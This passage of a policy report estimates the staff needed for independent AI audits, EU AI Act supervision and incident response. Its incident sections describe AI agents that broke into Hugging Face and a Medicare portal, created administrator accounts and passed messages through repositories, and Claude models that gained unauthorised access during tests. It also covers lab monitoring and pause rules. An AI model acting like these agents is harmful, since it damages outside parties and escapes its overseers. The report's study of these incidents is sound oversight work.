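Auditors of the most advanced AI systems are a much smaller group. Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that in March 2024 METR had 20 employees, including its founder, and was the only safety-testing organisation to have worked with leading AI companies. By October 2026 several had, but CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) still describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

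METR does much of the work. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, it published reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report and the results of a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Six of its employees were also working inside Anthropic. Six people would have been 30% of its staff in 2024. METR has since agreed to carry out two assessments at OpenAI.

METR is limited more by hiring than by money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In this report's terms, METR has a vacancy gap, while other evaluators may have too few funded posts. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field lacks a viable business model and that it is unclear who will pay.

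Rules on independence further shrink the supply of auditors. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from their employees, although it does use free access to their models. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. If large consultancies qualify as auditors, supply could grow within months, but most of that growth might not count under the letter's rule.

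The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The rule would be meant to protect trade secrets, but it could greatly increase the number of specialists needed. A biosecurity expert with two weeks of work at each of six companies could visit them in turn and finish in 12 weeks. If the companies all wanted their reviews in the same fortnight, they would need six such experts.

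### Laws, the White House accord and company pledges

Demand for auditors comes partly from state law. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks and allows public bodies to verify the developers' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which could eventually give planners a count of the people available.

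National policy is weaker. In late September 2026, leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC. A company could satisfy that wording with one auditor for a week or a permanent team of fifty.

On 15 October Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised earlier that month to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match him with "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer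 data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. A count of evaluators at Anthropic would give METR and SecureBio the same weight despite their different access.

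OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked them to its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* shows that their tasks differ widely. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to auditing, so a strict count would probably include only three auditors.

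Critics said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them (both statements are in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team.

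These limits on access also affect how many people are needed. An assessor who may read only approved documents can finish quickly, but one with an employee's access has far more material to get through. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with its output. He contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. Krell does not say how many people would be enough, and his company sells security services, but his argument about volume is sound.

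### How many auditors the pledges would require

A rough estimate needs three inputs:

staff needed = firms × auditors per firm × weeks per audit ÷ working weeks per auditor

An auditor who works 1,700 productive hours a year, at 40 hours a week, has 42.5 working weeks. The table assumes six firms, to match the number of signatories of the accord. Most of the other inputs come from recent engagements. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table also assumes that every firm receives the same treatment once a year and that embedded staff do no other work.

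| Form of audit at each of six firms | Auditors per firm | Weeks a year | Staff needed (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test of one safeguard | 2 | 3 | 0.8 |
| One team like Apollo's | 6 | 17 | 14 |
| Permanent team the size of METR's at Anthropic | 6 | 42.5 | 36 |
| Four teams like Apollo's | 24 | 17 | 58 |
| Permanent team of 30 (assumed) | 30 | 42.5 | 180 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, although every row could count as "an independent external auditor" under the accord. Uncertainty about the number of firms has a smaller effect. If a state law covered 20 firms instead of six, one team like Apollo's at each would take 48 FTE instead of 14. Legislators who want to know whether enough auditors exist would therefore have to specify the form of the audit first.

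Timing can raise the number of people needed well above the FTE figure. A team that spends 17 weeks on each audit can complete two and a half a year, so three teams, or 18 people, could cover six firms if the audits were spread out. If every report were due in the same month, the firms would need six teams at once, or 36 people for 14 FTE of work. Many of them would need other work for the rest of the year.

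Time on site is also a poor measure of the total work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated and spent a total of six days at OpenAI, Mother Jones reports. That makes 18 person-days, or 3.6 working weeks. If the formula included only those weeks, it would give half an FTE for one such investigation at each of six firms. But the researchers had so much material to analyse that they delegated much of the work to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs often lacked key details or were wrong. The estimate should also include the time people spend checking such outputs, writing the report and negotiating redactions.

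The two embedded teams of known size, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, have 12 people between them. Permanent teams of six at all six firms would need 36 people, three times as many, and teams of 30 would need 180. Companies of this size could easily fund 36 posts, but METR already has money for researchers it can't find. Some of the posts would therefore probably stay vacant at first, or go to people from consultancies that also do business with the companies they audit.

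## Official estimates and the staffing of public bodies

A government that proposes a law usually has to estimate what it will cost and how many officials it will need, whereas a voluntary pledge can leave the number of auditors open. The EU published cost and staffing estimates for the AI Act in 2021. Its hiring since then provides a partial check on the staffing estimate. Nobody can properly check the estimate of companies' costs yet, because the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

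### The 2021 estimate for human oversight

The company estimate comes from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Commission ordered while it was preparing the Act. The study uses the Standard Cost Model, a Dutch method for measuring the burden that a law creates:

cost of an activity = hours per activity × hourly wage × times a year

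Analysts break each legal duty into activities, such as filling in forms or attending training. They look up a time for each activity in standard tables, in this case the German government's, and then add the cost of purchases and extra staff.

The study's estimate for human oversight of one AI system is €7,764 a year. The hours below are based on the study's wage of €32 an hour.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
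|---|---|---|
| A tenth of an experienced data scientist's post | 200 | €6,400 |
| Administrative work on hiring | 10 | €320 |
| Software upgrades, including €500 of purchases | 9 | €788 |
| Staff training | 8 | €256 |
| Total | 227 | €7,764 |

Only the data scientist's time is available for overseeing the system, and 200 hours a year is just under four hours a week. (If a full post has 1,700 productive hours a year, a tenth of a post is only 170 hours.) At 15 minutes a case, the data scientist could review about 800 cases in those 200 hours, compared with the 40,000 cases at the benefits office in the first section.

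The tenth of a post for human oversight makes up 82% of the cost, but it is an example of what a company might need, not a figure from the standard tables. According to the study, human oversight doesn't fit those tables easily because its scope and form are so uncertain. A better estimate would require knowing, among other things, how many existing systems have too little oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, and whether companies would have to redesign their systems. Human oversight was the requirement mentioned most often in the position papers that organisations sent to the Commission.

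The form of oversight could change the result more than any other assumption. The Commission's 2020 White Paper, the policy document behind the study, gives four examples of oversight. A person may approve each output before it takes effect, review decisions afterwards, monitor the system with the power to stop it, or only set limits on it at the design stage. If a system makes 20,000 decisions a year and each takes five minutes to approve, approval would take 1,667 hours a year, or about one full-time post. Setting limits at the design stage would take almost no staff time once the system was running.

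### Oversight in proportion to price

The study bases staffing on the price of AI, not the number of cases. It assigns one-tenth of a post to each €170,000 worth of AI, a figure based on prices from vendors' websites, so a system that costs twice as much gets two-tenths. By this rule, the benefits office would get the 7.8 FTE it needs only if its system had cost about €13 million.

The study estimates the cost of compliance as a percentage of the cost of development, so it treats a system's exact price as secondary. But a cheap system can make as many decisions as an expensive one, and someone has to review them either way, so a percentage of development cost can misstate how much oversight a system needs.

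The study also treats companies that develop AI and companies that use it as one group. In its worked example, a developer sells a system to three companies for €50,000 each. Each purchase is 0.29 of a unit, which allows each company 59 hours of oversight a year, or a little over an hour a week. The developer can spread the cost of documentation across its customers, but they can't share oversight because each has its own cases.

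Most of the experts at a workshop on the study thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The study team kept the figure because it was an EU average and the critics worked in richer countries. A higher wage raises the cost of oversight but not the hours required, so the objection matters less for staffing than for budgets. It still affects staffing when a manager has a fixed budget, since €6,400 pays for 200 hours at €32 an hour but only 100 at €64.

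The study projects its costs to the whole EU but doesn't calculate staff numbers, which can be estimated by the same method. It projects that the EU would spend between €32 billion and €66 billion on AI in 2025, or about 186,000 to 390,000 units, and assumes that 10% of these would be high-risk. At a tenth of a post each, the high-risk units would need between 1,900 and 3,900 FTE.

The true range is wider. According to the study, the real share of high-risk systems is unknown, and a share of 20% would double both ends of the range. The calculation also uses only one year's spending, but companies keep systems for longer. If they kept them for three years, the number in use in 2025 would be about twice as high.

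However, the study also reduces the estimated cost, by up to half in the best-prepared industries, because it assumes that companies already do some of what the law requires. It judges preparedness by how intensively each industry uses data, so IT companies get a 50% reduction and transport companies less than 6%. Data use may be a reasonable guide to preparedness for record-keeping, but it is a poor one for oversight. An IT company can handle a great deal of data without having anyone review its systems' decisions, while a transport company may already have a control room.

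The study allows about 50 hours for the outside body that certifies a system, including six for human oversight. The total is about a fifth of the time that two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent testing OpenAI's monitoring. A manager with experience of regulation told the study team that a complex system could take two or three times as long as an average one.

### What the Commission did with the figures

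The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) puts the cost of compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for the supplier of an average high-risk system. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where appropriate. At €32 an hour, that is 156 to 250 hours a year.

The study's oversight estimate of €7,764 falls within the oversight range. For the other requirements, the study's estimate is about €21,500 a year per unit, and the Commission's figure for suppliers is at least two-thirds lower. Allowing for existing practice could explain part of the difference, but in the study this allowance reduced costs for 2025 by an average of only 36%.

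The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the European Commission's impact assessments, noticed the discrepancy. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the board's verdicts. After a meeting in December 2020, the board rejected the first draft, partly because it didn't make clear how large the costs would be for the systems the law covered. The board also asked for more detail on the costs to public authorities.

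In March 2021 the board approved a revised draft, but it still found that the Commission had neither properly justified its cost figures nor said where they came from. It told the Commission to explain where and why its figures differed from the study's. The study itself explains its method at length, but its most important input for oversight was a guess.

### Officials to enforce the Act

According to the proposal, each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time equivalent staff to supervise the Act, depending on the authorities it already had. That comes to between 27 and 675 across the 27 countries. The range reflects the uncertainty, but it isn't based on any stated number of inspections.

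At the study's figure of 50 hours per inspection, 27 officials could inspect about 900 systems a year and 675 could inspect about 23,000. On the study's lower market forecast, the EU would have about 18,600 high-risk units in 2025. The Commission's range would therefore cover anything from inspecting roughly one in 20 units a year to inspecting them all. A government would have to choose an inspection rate before it could use the range to set a budget.

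Many governments were slow even to decide which bodies would do the work. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities. In the available draft plans, several authorities in each country would share responsibility for checking products on the market. This makes the low end of the Commission's range unrealistic, because eight authorities that each need their own AI specialist can't share one FTE.

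In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, and one reason it gave was that member states had been late to set up national supervisory structures. It also wanted to move some supervision to EU level, partly because member states had trouble finding specialised staff.

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission asked for ten full-time equivalent posts for the EU's own institutions. The financial statement, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2024), lists five for the Commission and five for the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Commission's four administrators and one assistant would prepare 13 to 16 meetings, draft reports, work on changes to the list of high-risk uses and stay in contact with national authorities. The supervisor's five staff, a number the Commission based on past experience, would oversee AI systems developed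 by EU institutions.

### The EU AI Office

The final Act, adopted in 2024, also made the Commission the regulator of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the Commission set up the AI Office to do this work. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024) gives the office's planned size, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives its size in autumn 2025. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports the June 2026 figures from a Commission vice-president's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the latest count, which covers two of the office's units.

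| Date | Staff | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 5 | Commission staff needed under the proposed law |
| June 2024 | 140 | Planned size of the AI Office at the end of 2025: 60 existing staff and 80 new |
| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | People in post, with 35 more hires planned by the end of the year |
| June 2026 | over 140 | People in post, over 40 of them in the safety unit |
| End of July 2026 | 71 | People in post in the compliance and safety units, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027 |

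The AI Office has 28 times as many staff as the Commission estimated in 2021, but that total includes units for robotics research, innovation policy and socially beneficial uses of AI. The 71 people in the compliance and safety units are a fairer comparison with the estimate of 5, though even they do work that the 2021 proposal didn't include. Most of the increase from 5 to 71 probably comes from the change in the law.

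The later targets are a better test of the office's planning. In autumn 2025 the office had at least about 125 people, and 35 more hires would have brought it to about 160 by the end of the year. By June 2026 it had "more than 140". If these minimums are close to the true headcounts, the office grew by about 15 people in nine months, reached its original target of 140 up to half a year late, and was still about 20 people short of the newer target of 160.

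By then the Digital Omnibus was about to expand the office's work. Under the amendment, the office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time equivalents. It planned to reassign 15 from existing work and hire 38.

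The estimate includes a long list of tasks but not the number of systems to be supervised. The Commission instead made that number one of the indicators it would later use to judge the reform. Fifty-three FTE is about 90,000 hours a year, enough for 1,800 checks of 50 hours each or 180 investigations of 500 hours each. Readers cannot tell from the estimate which of these the office expects.

The Commission's budget assumed that the additional staff would work for half of 2026, but at the end of July it was still advertising contract posts and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. If these are largely the same posts as the 38, the staff will arrive at least several months late. The office gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, so it will have had them for months before the new staff arrive.

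### How many people the AI Office needs

According to Transformer, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for a much larger number, at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone, without giving a calculation. The think tank Pour Demain has proposed 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures are hard to compare directly because Voss's includes the compliance unit, which also works on other parts of the Act.

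By mid-September 2025, 27 AI companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The 71 people now in the two units amount to fewer than three per signatory. Voss's figure of 200 would mean about seven, and Pour Demain's 160 about six.

METR's team inside Anthropic has six people, so either proposal would let the office follow every signatory about as closely as METR follows Anthropic. If only six companies made models that needed such close attention, 36 people could do that part of the work. The office would still need staff for its other duties, which number well over 100 and include imposing fines. Whether it needs 71, 160 or 200 people therefore depends largely on how many companies it should study closely.

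### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found recent job advertisements from the office offering salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from the private sector.

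The pay scale seems to be a bigger obstacle than the total budget, because paying more would not cost the EU much. The Commission budgeted about €101,000 a year for each additional contract employee under the Digital Omnibus. Doubling that for 40 specialists would add about €4 million a year. The higher pay still wouldn't match what AI companies offer, but it might attract people from universities or smaller firms.

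Nationality rules reduce the number of candidates further. The office can employ only EU citizens, and Baneth believes there is also an unwritten political wish for a mix of nationalities from across the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European AI talent would be very small even if the office could hire more people. Many of the best-qualified candidates move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

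Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI and funds Transformer's publisher. If the office eventually fills 40 posts but each takes six months to fill, it loses 20 FTE in the first year. A plan that counts those posts from the first day will overestimate the work the office can do.

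Senior posts can take much longer to fill. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. Politis had reported by the end of July 2026 that Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, had been appointed. The search took at least nine months after applications closed, and possibly as many as nineteen. The safety unit also had no head in autumn 2025, so its existing staff had to start work without the manager who would normally have helped choose them.

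### Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew faster. It launched in 2023 and had about 250 employees by August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. Many of its technical roles are open to people of nearly all nationalities, and it pays more than a typical civil service job. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

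Funding may explain as much of the difference in staffing as hiring rules do. AISI began with £100 million (about $135 million) and the AI Office with €46.5 million (about $55 million). AISI had about 2.5 times the funding and, by autumn 2025, about twice the staff. The comparison is rough because the two sums may cover different periods. But if hiring rules were the main problem, the AI Office would probably have far fewer staff for its money than AISI, and the two ratios are similar.

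AISI's size is also no guide to how many people a regulator needs. It studies advanced models and has no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce. A regulator is less able to postpone work than a research organisation, because complaints and reports of serious incidents arrive whether or not staff are free to deal with them.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the federal government, has a budget of $10 million. Proposals would raise it to $20 million or $100 million. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, and the whole budget went on staff, these sums would pay for 40, 80 and 400 people. The actual numbers would be lower because testing also requires computing power. The tenfold difference between the current budget and the largest proposal probably reflects different ideas of what the centre is for, since it is too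 big to come from small disagreements about handling time.

More money would not necessarily increase staffing. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a Pentagon unit had filled only three of its ten posts. A larger budget would add posts, but the unit would first have to fill the seven that are vacant.

### Forecasting errors, funding gaps and hiring failures

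These shortfalls have different causes, so the remedy for one may do nothing for another. Faster recruitment might have filled the Pentagon's posts, but correcting an estimate that ignores the number of cases requires a better workload model.

| Case | Estimate or target | Actual position | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission staff for the AI Act | 5 | 71 in the two main units | Forecast for a narrower law |
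| AI Office at the end of 2025 | About 160 | Over 140 in June 2026 | Hiring |
| Compliance and safety units | 200, according to Voss | 71, with about 40 more posts expected | Funding, if Voss is right |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $20 million or $100 million | $10 million | Funding, if the proposals are right |
| Pentagon unit | 10 posts | 3 people | Hiring |
| Oversight in companies | 0.1 FTE per €170,000 of AI | Duties not yet in force | Forecast without a caseload |

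The funding gaps are the least certain entries because they depend on someone's opinion of what is needed. A legislature that rejects a request for 200 staff may be underfunding the work, or it may have judged correctly that 111 are enough. The hiring failures are easier to establish, but the figures would not distinguish a recruitment freeze from a shortage of suitable candidates.

Unfilled posts also make it harder to tell whether a staffing estimate was wrong. With three people, the Pentagon unit can't show whether ten would have been enough. The AI Office can limit its investigations to what its staff can handle, so it would have to record the cases it passed over in order to learn how many people it needs.

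## Incident reports and the labour they reveal

A regulator short of staff can leave cases unopened, but an organisation with an intruder in its systems has to respond with whoever is available. Their actions are therefore good evidence of how much work an incident creates. Several AI companies published detailed accounts of incidents in 2026. The accounts give dates, tasks and volumes of records, but very little about how many people responded or how long they worked.

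### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems over a weekend, between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then closed the flaws the agents had used, removed the intruder, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and tightened access controls. They also worked with outside forensic specialists, reported the incident to law enforcement and began checking whether it had affected customers' data. Hugging Face thanks teams who responded "around the clock" but does not disclose how many people or hours this took.

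OpenAI's responders were already working before the break-in because its agents had caused problems inside the company. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's responders did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5–6 July | Found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system, took it offline and rebuilt it |
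| 19–20 July | Investigated a new alert, connected it to Hugging Face, stopped the tests, disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| 23–29 July | Shut down work with the family of models mainly responsible, then found and shut down one more version |

OpenAI calls its response "whole-of-company" and names the security firm CrowdStrike among its outside advisers, but it gives no headcount or hours for its own staff. Its description could fit 20 people working two 40-hour weeks, which is 1,600 hours or 0.9 FTE, or 200 people working the same two weeks, which is 16,000 hours or 9.4 FTE. The 500 hours per incident assumed in the first section would cover only about six people for that period.

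More responders might not have prevented the break-in, because the on-call staff investigated the June alert and chose to let the test run. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but in early July the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant those messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also blames gaps in monitoring and governance.

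Stopping the June test alone would not have prevented the break-in, which came from tests that OpenAI launched from 7 July. A broader investigation might have delayed those tests, but someone would have had to connect what separate teams knew, which is a different problem from having too few people on call.

### Reading the records

The best-documented labour is that of the three outside investigators, who each spent six days at OpenAI, for a total of 18 person-days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they had to examine. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

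The messages and files alone would have taken 583 hours to read at 30 seconds each, four times the 144 hours in 18 eight-hour days. The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each. If they averaged two million, a person reading five tokens a second would need 111 hours for one transcript and about 144,000 hours for all of them, or 85 FTE.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. At $250,000 a year per employee, the cost assumed earlier for a US agency, that amount would pay for 1.6 people, or about 2% of the 85. The saving is smaller than this suggests because people still had to check the agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. Reading 1,000 pages at three minutes a page would take 50 hours, about a third of the investigators' time on site.

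Their checks found that one agent had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and that another had reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice the missing data for some time. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless think a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

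Hugging Face used AI in much the same way to analyse the attackers' logs, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days. The company's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. Ten people each reading one action per minute would need nearly four working days to get through them, so the claim is plausible.

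But the first AI models Hugging Face tried refused to analyse the logs, which contained real attack commands, because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Staff switched to an open-weight model, which they could run on the company's own machines. A response plan that relies on AI to read logs therefore needs a model already tested on such material. Otherwise, the planner may have to find people to read the logs during the incident.

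Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts to find out how often its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search found three incidents. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the search missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

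The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further case of similar severity. Reviewing these by hand, at 15 minutes each, would have taken about 1,350 full-time staff working for a year.

METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended. If three people worked on it full time, that would be 24 person-weeks, nearly seven times the 18 person-days of on-site work at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged a full investigation, including the causes in a model's training, could take weeks or months. The OpenAI figure is a poor guide to how much labour a complete investigation requires, because the work there did not cover the causes in training, the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's planned remedies.

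### Moving staff and pausing work

Anthropic has disclosed that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move together with the pauses that followed the July disclosures, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates it to early April, after the company had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The surge in staffing was therefore not a response to the July incidents.

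Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers spent a quarter of a year on the effort, they worked about 64,000 hours, equivalent to 37.5 people working full-time for a year. Researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

Most of this work was preventive engineering, such as removing unnecessary access to sensitive systems, so planners can't use it to estimate hours per incident. It does show how large a reserve one company could assemble. The 150 engineers outnumber the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had found at Anthropic. The effort also led product teams to stop developing most new features.

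Anthropic also reduced the amount of work that needed attention. By spring 2026 its teams were producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, faster than the company could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to decide each case. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and asked the environments' creators to test and fix them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments during the freeze and put them back only after repairs.

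A freeze on new environments can replace extra staff. Suppose a team of reviewers can vet 20 environments a week but receives 30. After ten weeks, 100 are waiting. If new ones stop arriving, the team can clear the backlog in five weeks. Without a freeze, it would have to vet 50 a week to finish in the same time, which would take two and a half times as many reviewers. A freeze also frees the people who normally produce new environments, as happened at Anthropic.

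But the backlog will return if the company restarts at 30 a week with the same team and process. A freeze also does little to improve reviewers' decisions. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones too. It also suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios reports that the training pauses were meant to give the company time to install real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems. Some environments remained paused until someone could review them manually. OpenAI likewise kept a significant number of workloads paused until they met its new security standard.

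Because of these pauses, the number of people at work understates how many the companies would have needed to run everything safely at once. Pausing also takes work. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 20 July and was still finding a version of the model to shut down nine days later.

### The Medicare delay

When headcounts are missing, the time between an incident and the response can also help identify staff shortages. On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Canberra, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

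| Stage | Time taken | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | up to 54 days | Nobody had detected it |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the agency on 10 September | at least 29 days | Not disclosed |
| Email until the agency's security staff saw it | 35.5 hours | Staff checked the inbox once a day |
| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days | Checking and internal escalation |

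The longest stage was detection. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it had begun after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government had missed it too, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. Extra incident responders would have been little help at this stage because they would have had no case to work on, but extra engineers to build monitoring might have shortened it.

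The next 29 days are harder to explain. If OpenAI's review had produced 80 findings that each took ten hours to check, five people would have needed four weeks, about the length of the delay. A single finding that waited four weeks for a lawyer's approval would have caused the same delay. OpenAI hasn't published how many findings there were or how many people handled them, so staffing is only a possible cause.

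Staffing and working hours probably did matter at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Security staff saw it on Friday afternoon and began validating it on Monday. A round-the-clock post at the inbox would have saved at most a day and a half, and weekend cover perhaps two days more. That post would take about five employees, at a relief factor of 5.1, and save less than four of the roughly 92 days between the break-in and the prime minister's office learning of it.

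The incident's severity also complicates the comparison, because a well-staffed team might reasonably have dealt with more serious cases first. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Albanese still considered the delay in telling the government unacceptable, and a team can give a case low priority and still notify the victim the same day.

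Average delay can also rise as detection improves. Undetected incidents are left out of the average, so a company that catches only obvious attacks may report an average delay of two days. If it then reviews old records and finds several incidents from months earlier, its average will rise sharply. A planner who took that increase as evidence of a staff shortage would penalise the company for reviewing its records.

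### How security teams size a response

Security teams normally combine a small group on an on-call rota, who can respond at any time, with a larger group they can call on for serious incidents. The person on duty carries on with other work or sleeps at home but must answer a page quickly. Severity levels determine which alerts justify waking someone and how many people should join the response.

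OpenAI introduced rules of this kind after the break-in. It aims to have its monitors notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system that stops tests automatically if nobody answers. Under both measures, activity pauses by default when there aren't enough staff to respond in time.

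The rule would require a rota of 18 trained people if each of the three teams kept one person on call and nobody was on duty more than one week in six. They might spend little time on alerts, though. Ten false alarms a week, each taking three people half an hour, would add up to 780 hours a year, or about half of one full-time job.

OpenAI says, based on its own retrospective testing, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The benefit would have depended on how the team responded. In June the on-call staff received an alert and let the test continue, so the new requirement to pause when in doubt may matter more than the earlier page.

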